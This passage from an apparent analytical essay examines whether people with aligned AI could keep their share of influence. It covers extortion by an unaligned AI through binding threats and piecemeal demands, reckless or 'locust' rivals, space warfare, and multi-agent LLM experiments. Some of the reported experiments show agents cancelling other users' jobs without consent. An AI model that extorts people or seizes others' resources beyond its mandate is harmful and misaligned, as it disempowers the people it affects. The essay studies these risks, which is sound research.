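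A treaty would also need almost everyone to take part. One commenter pointed out that if half of the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. Fast growth makes this worse. If half of all industry stopped growing and the other half kept doubling every year, the growing half would produce as much heat as all of industry would have, only one year later. If 99% stopped, the remaining 1% would take less than seven extra years. So the states that signed would also have to be able to stop those that didn't. By contrast, a minority who ignore good advice about keeping their influence mostly lose their own share.

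Duvenaud later asked, in a comment on the review *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Duvenaud imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might rush to make binding commitments before their rivals did. The less sophisticated ones might also refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing power under it. Duvenaud was unsure which would happen, and neither side of the discussion had direct evidence.

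### Enough to live on

People also need some minimum amount to survive. If staying alive costs 5 units, 99% of a total of 2 is not enough, because it comes to only 1.98. In general, people survive only if

share × total ≥ cost of staying alive

In a growing economy, a fixed cost soon becomes easy to meet. Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of today's world output. Another commenter objected that living as comfortably as people do now takes closer to 100%, but even that would be only 0.1% of an economy a thousand times larger.

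Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Duvenaud compared this to monkeys living in a valuable forest next to a human city. Loyal human representatives speak for the monkeys but can't generate wealth as well as other humans do. Taxes and enormous offers for the land eventually push even monkeys with index funds to sell, and they then go bankrupt paying rent. Rising prices threaten people who have already lost most of their share. If people still owned 99% of the land, higher prices would mostly make them richer.

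Even people who can afford to live might not be allowed to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Duvenaud suggested that the resources that support one "legacy human" might instead support millions of simulated beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping the human alive could then seem irresponsible, however small a share of the economy it used.

Heat raises the cost of living whoever owns the land, since people on a very hot planet would need sealed and cooled places to live. A model in Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, helps to show how far this could go. Humans hold a share x of a fixed stock of resources, and their welfare is

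1 − e^(−s × x)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands, and x is the share of them that people hold. Before AI, people hold everything and s is 1. Afterwards, they are as well off as before only if s × x is at least 1, so they need a share of at least 1/s. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

An AI with no concern for people might not leave them that tenth. In the simplest version of the model, where the AI loses nothing from conflict, leaving people a tenth benefits the AI only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Mohseni also shows that a bargain can be peaceful and efficient and still leave people worse off than before AI, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if talks failed.

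Aligned AI would remove that conflict of interest, but it wouldn't by itself keep s high. Mohseni assumes that AI raises s, whereas a ruined environment would lower it. If s fell to 0.5, people would need a share of 2 to be as well off as before, so even owning the whole stock would leave them worse off.

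## Rivals who threaten destruction or want it

People can also lose both their share and the total being shared. In one of Christiano's cases, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99% cannot copy this strategy. Christiano had no firm view of how serious the problem is, but could imagine it being very serious.

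Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 of the world's 100 units of resources and people hold the other 99. Each side would lose its whole share if the world were destroyed. The AI's threat to destroy it is therefore easy to believe, while people who made the same threat would be risking far more than the AI. Copying the AI's strategy fails too. If the AI and 99 human groups each demanded half of the world, the demands would add up to 50 worlds. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because it is about unit-sum games, in which nobody can destroy anything.

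### Whether to give in

Let p be the chance that the AI carries out its threat if people refuse. Then

people's amount if they concede = 50

people's expected amount if they refuse = 99 × (1 − p)

Refusing is better only if p is below 49/99, or about 49%. If p is 30%, refusing leaves people with 69 units on average. If p is 60%, it leaves them with about 40, so they would do better to concede.

Smaller demands are harder to refuse.

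| Total the AI demands | What people keep if they concede | Refusing is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 | 1% |
| 11 | 89 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 49% |
| 91 | 9 | 91% |

The AI could therefore do better by asking for one unit at a time. After 49 such demands it would hold 50 units, and each time people would have preferred to refuse only if they thought p was below 1% or 2%.

These figures assume that people value each unit equally. If half the world were nearly as good to them as all of it, they should concede sooner. For example, if value grew with the square root of the amount, the limit for the original demand would fall from 49% to 29%.

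The figures also assume that the worst outcome is worth nothing, but some threats are to create something worse than nothing. *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) warns that such threats could undo much of what groups with different values gain by trading. In its example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones. On those views, the paper points out, most of the value of the future could disappear even if only a small fraction of resources went into carrying out threats. Suppose the AI in the 100-unit world could cause suffering that people considered ten times as bad as their 99 units were good. Refusing would then be better only if p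 were below 4.5%.

### A policy of refusing

So far p has been a fixed number, but the AI predicts how people will respond before deciding whether to make a threat. Once people have refused, an AI that values its own unit has no reason to destroy the world. To be believed, it has to commit in advance to carrying out the threat, perhaps by building a weapon it can't switch off.

Let q be the chance that people give in to a binding threat. The AI expects 50 × q units if it makes the threat and keeps 1 unit if it doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if q is above 2%. People who are known to refuse all such threats should therefore rarely receive any. People who judge each threat separately will give in whenever p is above 49%, which gives the AI a reason to raise p as high as it can.

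A policy of refusal protects people only if the AI learns of it before binding itself to its threat. Once the AI is bound, refusing leaves people with nothing, while conceding would leave them with 50. The AI therefore wants to bind itself before people settle on their policy. Because each side gains by committing first, both may rush and fail to notice what the other has done. If the AI has bound itself to attack and people have bound themselves to refuse, the world ends and both sides have nothing, although the AI would have preferred to keep its original unit and people would have preferred to concede.

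A mistaken belief can have the same effect. If people would never give in but the AI puts q at 5%, it will make the threat and then have to carry it out.

### Aligned systems that can't agree

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Stefan Torges argues that two AI systems could end up in this position even if both were aligned with people. Torges compares the problem to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments came close to total nuclear war, even though both would have considered it a moral catastrophe and either would probably have preferred complete surrender. Torges argues that even superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding such a war.

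One difficulty is that many deals may be efficient, and each party prefers a different one. In a standard example from game theory, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one would rather hear Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their own choice, they go alone, which both like less than going to either concert together.

The same can happen when two AI systems divide territory. Suppose the territory is worth 100 units and each AI represents half of humanity. The first AI makes a single offer, and if the second refuses, they fight a war that leaves each side with 10. The first AI thinks a 60–40 split in its favor is fair because its people did more to develop the territory. The second is committed to refusing anything below 45, so it turns down the offer and they go to war. Both systems were trying to do what their people wanted. Neither side gained influence relative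 to the other, since each still holds half of the total, but the total has fallen from 100 to 20.

The second AI would have done better to accept 40 units in this case, but a system that accepted every offer would encourage others to make bad ones. Torges suggests that an AI might acquire such a commitment by learning, in training against other agents, that refusing unfair offers leads to better outcomes, or by imitating people who refuse them. Torges also suggests that its overseers might build the commitment in deliberately, in a race to commit before their rivals.

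Human standards of fairness differ in a similar way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which average offers usually fell between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Most studies have found that people cooperate less when playing with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges considers this weak evidence, because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

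The parties may also hold different beliefs about each other. One system may mean its threat while the other takes it for a bluff. Both could be reasoning well from expectations they picked up in training, and they may never see enough of each other's behavior to correct those expectations.

Leaving these problems to smarter AI systems may not solve them, because any rule for choosing between deals will favor one side. The systems would have to bargain over the rule, and then perhaps over how to choose the rule. Torges grants that they might reason their way to principles both could accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce systems that do this. They might also fight a limited war and then return to negotiations, unless their weapons were too destructive or they could not revoke their commitments.

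Torges therefore thinks AI developers should coordinate early, while they are still unsure which arrangement would favor them. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. Other researchers have looked for safe Pareto improvements, which are ways to make failed bargains less destructive without settling who should win.

This weakens Kosoy and Shulman's 2021 hope that honest and capable AI advisers would bring their users to an agreement. The advisers could warn everyone about a war and still disagree about the terms for avoiding it. But Torges gives no estimate of how often bargaining would fail, and the Cuban Missile Crisis ended in a deal.

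People can also lose out when bargaining succeeds. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people with the right moral views may be less willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

### Reckless agents

An agent can also endanger everyone without making threats. Christiano considers agents that don't care whether the world survives, and so can use productive but risky strategies that more cautious agents can't copy.

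Suppose an AI and 99 human groups each hold one unit of resources, and a technology doubles its user's resources but has a 1% chance of destroying the world each time someone uses it. If only the AI uses it, once, and the world survives, the AI will have 2 units and people will still have 99. The human share falls from 99% to 98%, and the risk of destruction lowers people's expected amount to 98 units. If all 99 groups copy the AI, they keep their 99% share and double their resources, provided that the world survives. But the chance of surviving all hundred uses is only 37%, so people's expected amount is about 72 units, roughly a quarter less than if they had held back.

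If people hold back, their share shrinks further each time the AI repeats the gamble. After seven uses, the AI would have 128 units and people would hold less than half of the total. Their expected amount would still be about 92 units, more than they would get by copying even the first use.

Christiano thought recklessness probably wasn't a major problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to do this, but he doubted they were rare enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this comparison depends on technology and could change. But his argument only ranks recklessness below malice, which could itself be a large danger.

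### When a rival likes the waste

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is a negative-sum dynamic, in which competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. Examples include arms races and Hanson's race to burn the cosmic commons. The second is a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, in which competition puts good values at a disadvantage even if it wastes nothing.

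All parties would want a negative-sum dynamic to end. Carlsmith is optimistic that they can avoid many of these dynamics by coordinating, and notes a common hope that better technology will make coordination easier. But if some values have a built-in advantage, those who hold them benefit from the competition and have no reason to stop it.

Either problem can occur without the other. In the table below, people start with 99 of 100 units. The figures in the last case are invented.

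| | The total stays at 100 | The total falls |
|---|---|---|
| People keep a 99% share | Everyone produces in peace: people have 99 | 100 players grab from one another: people have 0.99 |
| People lose share | People concede to the AI's threat: they have 50 | A rival burns resources to get ahead: people have 20 out of 40 |

The strategy-stealing assumption holds in the contest that ruins everyone, but it fails when people concede to the threat and nothing is destroyed. Solving one problem may therefore not help with the other. A truce would recover almost everything the contest wasted, but it wouldn't help people who had conceded, because they would already be at peace and the AI wouldn't agree to give back what it gained.

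Carlsmith's main example of a built-in advantage is a "locust", an agent that wants to consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. People can copy a paperclip maximizer's strategy because both want to gather resources to use later. A locust has no later use in mind, so when it reaches a new galaxy, it might burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No one who wanted the galaxy for something else, including a paperclip maximizer, would do this.

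A 1% difference in speed could be enough to win a galaxy if the first party to arrive keeps it. If two parties set off at close to the speed of light for a galaxy 100 million light-years away, and one is 1% faster, it arrives about a million years earlier.

People and a paperclip maximizer could agree to stop burning galaxies for speed. If both slowed down equally, each would win the same races as before and have much more left at the end. A locust would gain nothing from this agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxy. Carlsmith compares making such a deal with a locust to cooperating with a leopard. A locust would also gain nothing from a deal to limit an arms race, because it enjoys building weapons.

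That rules out an agreement to stop the waste, but it may not rule out every agreement. A locust that expected to lose a war might leave the other galaxies alone if people gave it a few to burn. A locust that was winning would have no reason to settle for this.

### How likely are such rivals?

Carlsmith admits that the example is somewhat unfair, because it lets the critic search all possible values for some that beat ours. Nobody has seen a competitor like the locusts, and the real ones may have values no more competitive than ours. Some may even share our handicaps, such as moral limits on what they will do or fragile creatures to protect.

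Less extreme values could also have an advantage. An agent willing to lie, cheat and steal can use strategies that a more honest one has ruled out. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of making sure they do. Carlsmith also doubts that the success of liberal societies over the past hundred years is much evidence about which political systems would be most competitive in the long run.

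Christiano raised a similar concern in the comments under his 2019 post. He wrote that even after researchers understood alignment, some people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The AI would then gain influence for its values without defeating anyone.

Competition may also create locusts gradually. Growth and power are useful for almost any goal, and agents that come to value them for their own sake may do slightly better than agents that don't. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* follows Hanson in describing how this could happen among space colonists.

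Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their communities could support more people and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. They could copy their rivals' strategy, but only by giving up the way of life they would have wanted to protect.

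A world of locusts might have some value. They would need spaceships and probably great intelligence, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, they would be too. Carlsmith is less hopeful that their world would contain pleasure, beauty or kindness to the weak. He thinks we shouldn't simply let unlimited competition happen, because it could plausibly be extremely bad.

### Would distance protect people?

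How much locusts could destroy depends partly on whether they can take galaxies that others have already settled. One commenter on Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on “Can goodness compete?”* thought space conflict was about 80% likely to favor the defender. Distant resources are hard to reach, the commenter reasoned, so whoever gets there first could protect them with a small fraction of their value. On this view, leaving locusts completely alone would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value.

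In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Beren Millidge (2025) develops this idea by imagining a war between advanced civilizations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, galaxies 2.5 million light-years apart. The attacker could pool the energy of its stars to fire a laser powerful enough to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But it would see its targets where they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars move predictably enough to hit, but habitats that keep changing course could be almost anywhere by then.

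Missiles can steer toward moving targets. But a missile traveling at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender could make it miss by blinding its sensors and pushing it slightly off course, which takes much less energy than launching it. Invasion ships would have to slow down before arriving, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

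Millidge concludes that an attacker would probably use more resources in such a war than it could gain, which gives a paperclip maximizer a good reason not to attack. In *War in space*, an account of Millidge's analysis for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin notes that an attacker that values the other civilization's destruction for its own sake may be an exception. A prepared defender would probably survive even this attacker, but Millidge expects such wars to last for millions of years and permanently reduce what both sides can achieve. The defender might also have to take its stars apart in advance and scatter its habitats, which is less efficient than living around the stars, so each galaxy would be worth less even though its territory would be safe.

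Millidge's argument assumes known physics and a defender that is already mature and on guard. People who still lived on one planet or around a few stars would be easy targets. The commenter who gave the 80% estimate also noted that the most efficient structures in space might be unable to dodge an attack.

The 20% figure also assumes that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage and nothing is lost if defenders do. But defenders can protect only the galaxies they have already reached, and Carlsmith's locusts gain their advantage in the race to reach galaxies first. If locusts won a tenth of the galaxies in that race even in a universe that favored defenders, the expected loss would be 28% instead of 20%. Strong defenses would then protect the locusts' galaxies as well. Wiblin similarly concludes from Millidge's argument that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a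 comparatively short period of settlement could decide almost everything.

The same commenter also worried about vacuum decay, which strong defenses would do little against. In this hypothetical process, empty space falls into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads outward, destroying whatever it reaches. The commenter put the chance that agents in our universe could cause it at around 40%. If they could, even an agent with very few resources could make Christiano's threat, and could destroy everything unless someone was watching everywhere.

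### Constraining the competition

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent or limit some kinds of competition, at least with locusts. People might ban the creation of agents with locusts' values, or restrict reproduction, military buildup and the settlement of space. A ban would have to come before locusts grew strong, since they would never agree to it afterwards.

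Carlsmith finds this frightening as well. Whoever had enough power to prevent every dangerous competitor from arising could also become a tyrant. A less cruel authority could still be incompetent, or could end experiment and growth. Carlsmith compares the policy to Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Supporters of such controls tend to imagine the best version of them, but might get a much worse one. The controls might also fail, because they would have to deal with unforeseen threats and with changes in the values of those in charge.

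Assadi considers three conditions that could each stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are absent, the risk is at least the chance that all three are absent. For example, someone might accept the 20% chance that defenders lack the advantage, and assume a 50% chance of no world government and, if there is none, a 50% chance of no strong cooperation. The risk would then be at least 5%, provided that the chance of defenders lacking the advantage doesn't depend on the other two conditions. Assadi also warns that trying to reduce this risk might fail or create other serious risks.

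If defenders had the advantage, people could ignore many competitors without needing a central authority to restrain them. But another commenter on Carlsmith's talk pointed out that this would also protect a distant regime that caused enormous suffering, because nobody could successfully invade to stop it. If attackers had the advantage, settlements that began as friends might later destroy each other. The commenter worried in both cases that people may never be able to call back the first probes they launch.

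## Experiments with shared resources and one agent per person

Researchers have begun to test part of Christiano's argument on a small scale by giving each person or role an AI agent, letting the agents draw on a shared resource, and measuring what the group gets. These experiments bear on his premise that parties eventually reach efficient bargains, but not on his premise about distant stars. They also don't show whether people with aligned AI can match an unaligned rival, because none pits people's agents against an AI with goals of its own.

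### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares two ways of representing a group of users. Either each user has their own agent, and the agents can message one another, or a single agent, called the coordinator, serves everyone. The study covers 77 scenarios and up to five models, with 20 runs of most scenarios.

The scenarios have four settings. Researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process. Programmers need their changes tested and merged before a software release, but there isn't time to test them all. Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, so each needs an appointment that someone else already has. Personal assistants arrange a shared food order or trip.

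In one scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their 92 jobs need 288 million. Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten for a paper, Omar's 40 are routine, and Rosa says her two can wait until Friday. All the jobs start automatically and, if nobody stepped in, would use up the budget in a little over five hours. Nadia's, Viktor's and Omar's jobs take about 15 hours each, so none of them would finish. Each researcher would get the same 35% of the tokens they needed, but almost no work would be finished. The same budget would be enough to finish all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's.

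The table gives average results for two of the models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5, one agent for everyone | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for everyone | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release: value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
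| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the personal assistant setting, one user makes a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met this request in its final order about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The coordinator resembles the human bloc in the 100-player contest, and the separate agents resemble the independent groups. But the players in the contest lost the total by grabbing too much, while many agents in the token setting did nothing. The proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Some agents running on GPT and Qwen models did grab resources, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario,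 probably because the interference freed some of the budget for jobs that could finish.

There is less evidence about shares. Paliskara and colleagues measured how evenly users fared only in the ten token scenarios with four users, where Opus 5 spread results more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. This measure leaves out runs in which all four users got nothing, which are the clearest cases of equal outcomes with a collapsed total. The best plan is also uneven, since it puts Nadia's jobs ahead of Omar's. So the experiment clearly shows that the total fell, but not that everyone's share stayed the same.

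Fairly simple remedies recovered much of the loss, though each setting needed a different one. In the token budget setting, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader with no jobs of its own and instructions to rank jobs by value. In the software setting, teams reached 97% of the best result when everyone knew the release manager's priorities and a leader dropped the least important change. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients the same day raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%.

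The personal assistants' main problem was timing. The agent that placed the order almost always received the special request, but in many runs it ordered before reading the request. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this change.

In all four settings, the researchers supplied the remedy and every agent worked under it. Rivals would first have to agree on a leader or an order of priority, and as Torges pointed out, any rule for choosing will favor one side.

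### How much of the loss is clumsiness?

Part of the gap may not come from users wanting different things. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a finding that two models working together do worse than one alone. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav et al., 2026) tested eight models as agents that lost nothing by sharing information and were told to maximise the group's success. Some of the models still withheld information that others needed.

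Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice when the group needs them to make different ones. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they divided their requests well. With no extra information, groups running on a model called Sol completed six on average. When all nine agents saw the same arbitrary number, the average fell to 5.1. When each agent saw a different number, the average rose to 7.25. The different numbers changed which agents requested the most popular option, but the group as a whole requested it about as often as before.

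The proof for the copying recipe requires coalition members to draw their actions independently. If millions of people relied on copies of one AI model, they might all make the same move without intending to, which would violate this requirement.

### Equal users of a shrinking reserve

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation, AI agents managed common resources such as a fishery. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

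Newer models can do this when the resource is plentiful. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model acted as electricity users who shared an energy reserve. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own supply going and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve provided to everyone later. The agents couldn't communicate. If they asked for more in total than was left, each got the same fraction of its request.

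All three models in the experiment preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as they needed. When their needs exceeded its fastest refill rate by 20%, all three ran it down. Over 24 rounds, the reserve averaged 39% to 58% below the level at which it refilled fastest.

The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. In this version of the experiment, a half-full reserve holds 30 kilowatt-hours and regains about 9.2 per round, while a reserve holding 10 regains only about 5.1. Together, the agents wanted 11 per round. To stay within the fastest refill rate, each would have had to give up less than half a kilowatt-hour of the ten it used every night. They had equal access and the same needs, and by taking slightly too much they all reduced what they could have later.

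Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated what selfish but farsighted users would do. If such users valued each round at 95% of the one before, they would preserve the reserve without an agreement. If they valued it at 90%, they would run the reserve down about as far as the worst of the three models did. The agents' main problem therefore seems to have been impatience rather than an unavoidable conflict of interest, and a better adviser might have corrected it.

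Letting agents make their own rules can also help. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tested this with five agents in a version of GovSim's fishery. Making their own rules raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but this advantage disappeared when the fishery could no longer feed all five.

### Earning more than the neighbors

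In a game with a shared danger, some newer models cooperate reliably. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to contribute a total of 120 to a pool. If the pool falls short, a catastrophe may destroy everything the players have kept. Four of the five models contributed roughly their fair share of 20 units at every level of risk above zero.

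When the chance of catastrophe is 90%, a player's share can hold steady or even rise while the amount it expects falls. If all six players pay 20, each keeps 20, but if nobody pays, each expects only 4. Everyone has a sixth of the total in both cases, but the total falls from 120 to 24. If five players pay 20 and the sixth pays 10, the pool falls short. The sixth then expects 3 units and the others expect 2 each, so paying less raises the sixth player's share from 17% to 23% but cuts its amount from 20 to 3. Huynh and colleagues prove that, unless the catastrophe is certain, whoever pays less always expects to earn more than the others.

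The models' cooperation looks more like habit than judgment. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, and all five paid something even when their partners' behavior made every payment a loss. This cooperation might not last if users switched to whichever agents earned the most, which Huynh and colleagues also simulated. In a population of one group of six, switching favored the model that paid least, and the group avoided catastrophe less often. In a larger population that kept mixing into new groups of six, switching favored a model that paid exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. A free rider always earns more than the rest of its group, but in the larger population it also competes with agents from groups that avoided catastrophe.

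Large groups did much worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write selfish and public-spirited strategies for AI assistants. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy others with higher earnings. The table shows how well the users were doing by the end, from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

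| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a common resource | 91% | 15% |

In the harvesting game, if all players show restraint, they together take half of the resource each round, and it grows back completely. If they all harvest intensively, they take everything in the first round and nothing grows back. Over 20 rounds, restraint gives every player ten times as much, even though each player's share of the harvest is the same either way. The difference between small and large groups is consistent with the contest model, in which less survives as the number of independent players grows. But the assistants were anonymous and couldn't negotiate, so the simulation omits the main way a large group might keep the resource from running out.

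### Striking first and spending too much

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a game closer to an arms race. In each period, two agents choose whether to attack, and the game ends if either does. An agent does best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by staying peaceful when the other attacks. Both prefer mutual peace to attacking each other.

Across 80 games with four models, 65% ended in war, nearly always in the first period. In about half of these wars, both agents attacked, so neither gained relative to the other and both were worse off than in peace. With three agents instead of two, 81% of games ended in war. When two agents knew that the game would last ten periods, every game ended in war. When they didn't know the length but could exchange messages, the figure fell to 42.5%, although nothing stopped an agent from promising peace and then attacking.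 These agents could not inspect each other's weapons or recover from a first mistake, so the differences between versions of the game are more informative than the percentages themselves, which are a poor guide to how often real powers would fight.

Human players also waste resources in contests, and often spend more than the equilibrium predicts. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024), an experimental study, cites a survey of this overspending and a paper that attributes it to a desire to win. If two equal players compete for a prize of 100 under Tullock's formula, each spends 25 in equilibrium and keeps 25 on average. If each spends 40 instead, their chances of winning are still equal, but each keeps only 10 on average. A desire to win would fit the results of Koçkesen and colleagues on players who care about rank.

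It isn't clear whether AI agents would overspend in the same way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed fifteen studies that compared language models with people in strategic games. In most kinds of game, the models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people were. The review found no published comparison for Tullock contests, the games most like the struggle for influence in this argument.

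### What binding agreements change

The best evidence on enforceable agreements comes from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games where everyone gains if everyone cooperates but each player has a reason not to. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, so again the players can have equal shares of a large total or a small one.

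They then changed the rules in several ways and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved on average.

| Rules | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One round, no agreement | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of their past behavior | 23–32% |
| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for players who choose to use it | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

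The players proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who switched to better-performing models. Under contracts, mediators or repeated play, switching raised the gain to 99% or more, but without them it reduced the gain to about 2%. Copying whoever earns most can therefore raise or lower the total, depending on what agreements the players can make.

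Contracts helped some players more than others. On a scale where 0 is the result if nobody cooperates and 1 is the result if everyone does, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Every model did better with contracts than without them. An agreement can therefore increase how much everyone gets while widening the gap between skilled and unskilled bargainers.

It is uncertain whether more capable advisers would coordinate better, as Kosoy and Shulman hoped. Without any agreement, GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, cooperated about half the time in most of the games, while the newer models almost never did. But the newer models made much better use of mediators and contracts. This gives some support to the idea that capable AIs can avoid waste by bargaining, provided that something enforces their agreements. In these games, software enforced them automatically,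 only a few points were at stake, and no player could change the rules. Nobody chose these models for their skill at negotiation, and several of the other studies used small, cheap models. Superhuman advisers might do far better, but they would also need a way to enforce agreements between rivals who could gain a great deal by breaking them.

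## Can the promise be extended to absolute outcomes?

How well people live depends on more than their share. As a formula,

people's welfare = v(share × total) − losses outside the division

Here v is a function that turns resources into value for people. The losses outside the division are losses of things like living oceans, which nobody can hold in reserve as influence. So a promise about welfare requires that people keep their share, that the parties don't waste the total, that competition ruins little outside the division, and that we know v.

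An efficient outcome would rule out waste and some of the outside losses. In the example of the hundred owners, building on Earth was inefficient because almost all of them would have paid to keep the oceans. But a bargain protects only what some party to it values at the time. It may do nothing for animals, and people who haven't yet worked out what they want may give up something they would later want.

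Even if we know people's share of influence and know that the outcome is efficient, we still can't determine their welfare. Suppose people and an AI each have half the influence over 100 units of resources. All three outcomes in this table are efficient.

| What the two sides want | Efficient outcome | Value to people, compared with having everything |
|---|---|---|
| Both want all the resources, and value is proportional to the amount | 50 units each | 50% |
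| Both want all the resources, and value grows with the square root of the amount | 50 units each | 71% |
| People want only the 50 units nearest Earth, and the AI wants only the rest | Each takes the units it wants | 100% |

The gains in the last row come from trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* argues that such gains are much less likely between groups that value each extra unit of resources as much as the last.

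The shape of v matters less to people with a 99% share, which is worth 99% of everything if value is proportional to resources and 99.5% under the square-root rule. But a bargain can be efficient even in a world that is already in ruins, because efficiency is relative only to the options that remain.

### Waiting for an efficient bargain

Christiano assumes that diverse parties eventually reach efficient outcomes. If they did so soon, they would protect most of the total. The best objection is that they may do irreversible damage before then.

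Suppose the parties have a chance p of reaching an agreement each year, and each year they fail, they destroy a fraction δ of whatever is left. Then

expected fraction of the total saved = p / (p + δ − pδ)

If p is 10%, they save on average 92% of the total when δ is 1%, 69% when it is 5%, and 36% when it is 20%. The formula also covers sudden disasters, since a 5% yearly chance of losing everything has the same average effect as losing 5% every year. So the premise is a good approximation only if agreement tends to come much faster than destruction.

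*freeing thucydides*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to expect rivals to agree. War destroys things they value, so they can almost always find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. For example, suppose two powers dispute 100 units, the stronger would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would destroy 40 units. Fighting would give them 42 and 18 units on average, while a lottery for all 100 units with the same odds would give them 70 and 30. Following the political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell, the post explains that states still fight because they hide or misrepresent the information they would need to find a settlement, and because they can't trust each other to keep one.

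### AI systems that enforce agreements

Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them, but rival states have no such enforcer. *freeing thucydides* suggests that AI systems could fill this role. An AI that controls weapons might come with strong guarantees that it would follow agreed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. To build trust, rival AIs could inspect each other's weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), hold weights in joint custody, or train a successor together. Small early agreements might then lead quickly to larger ones.

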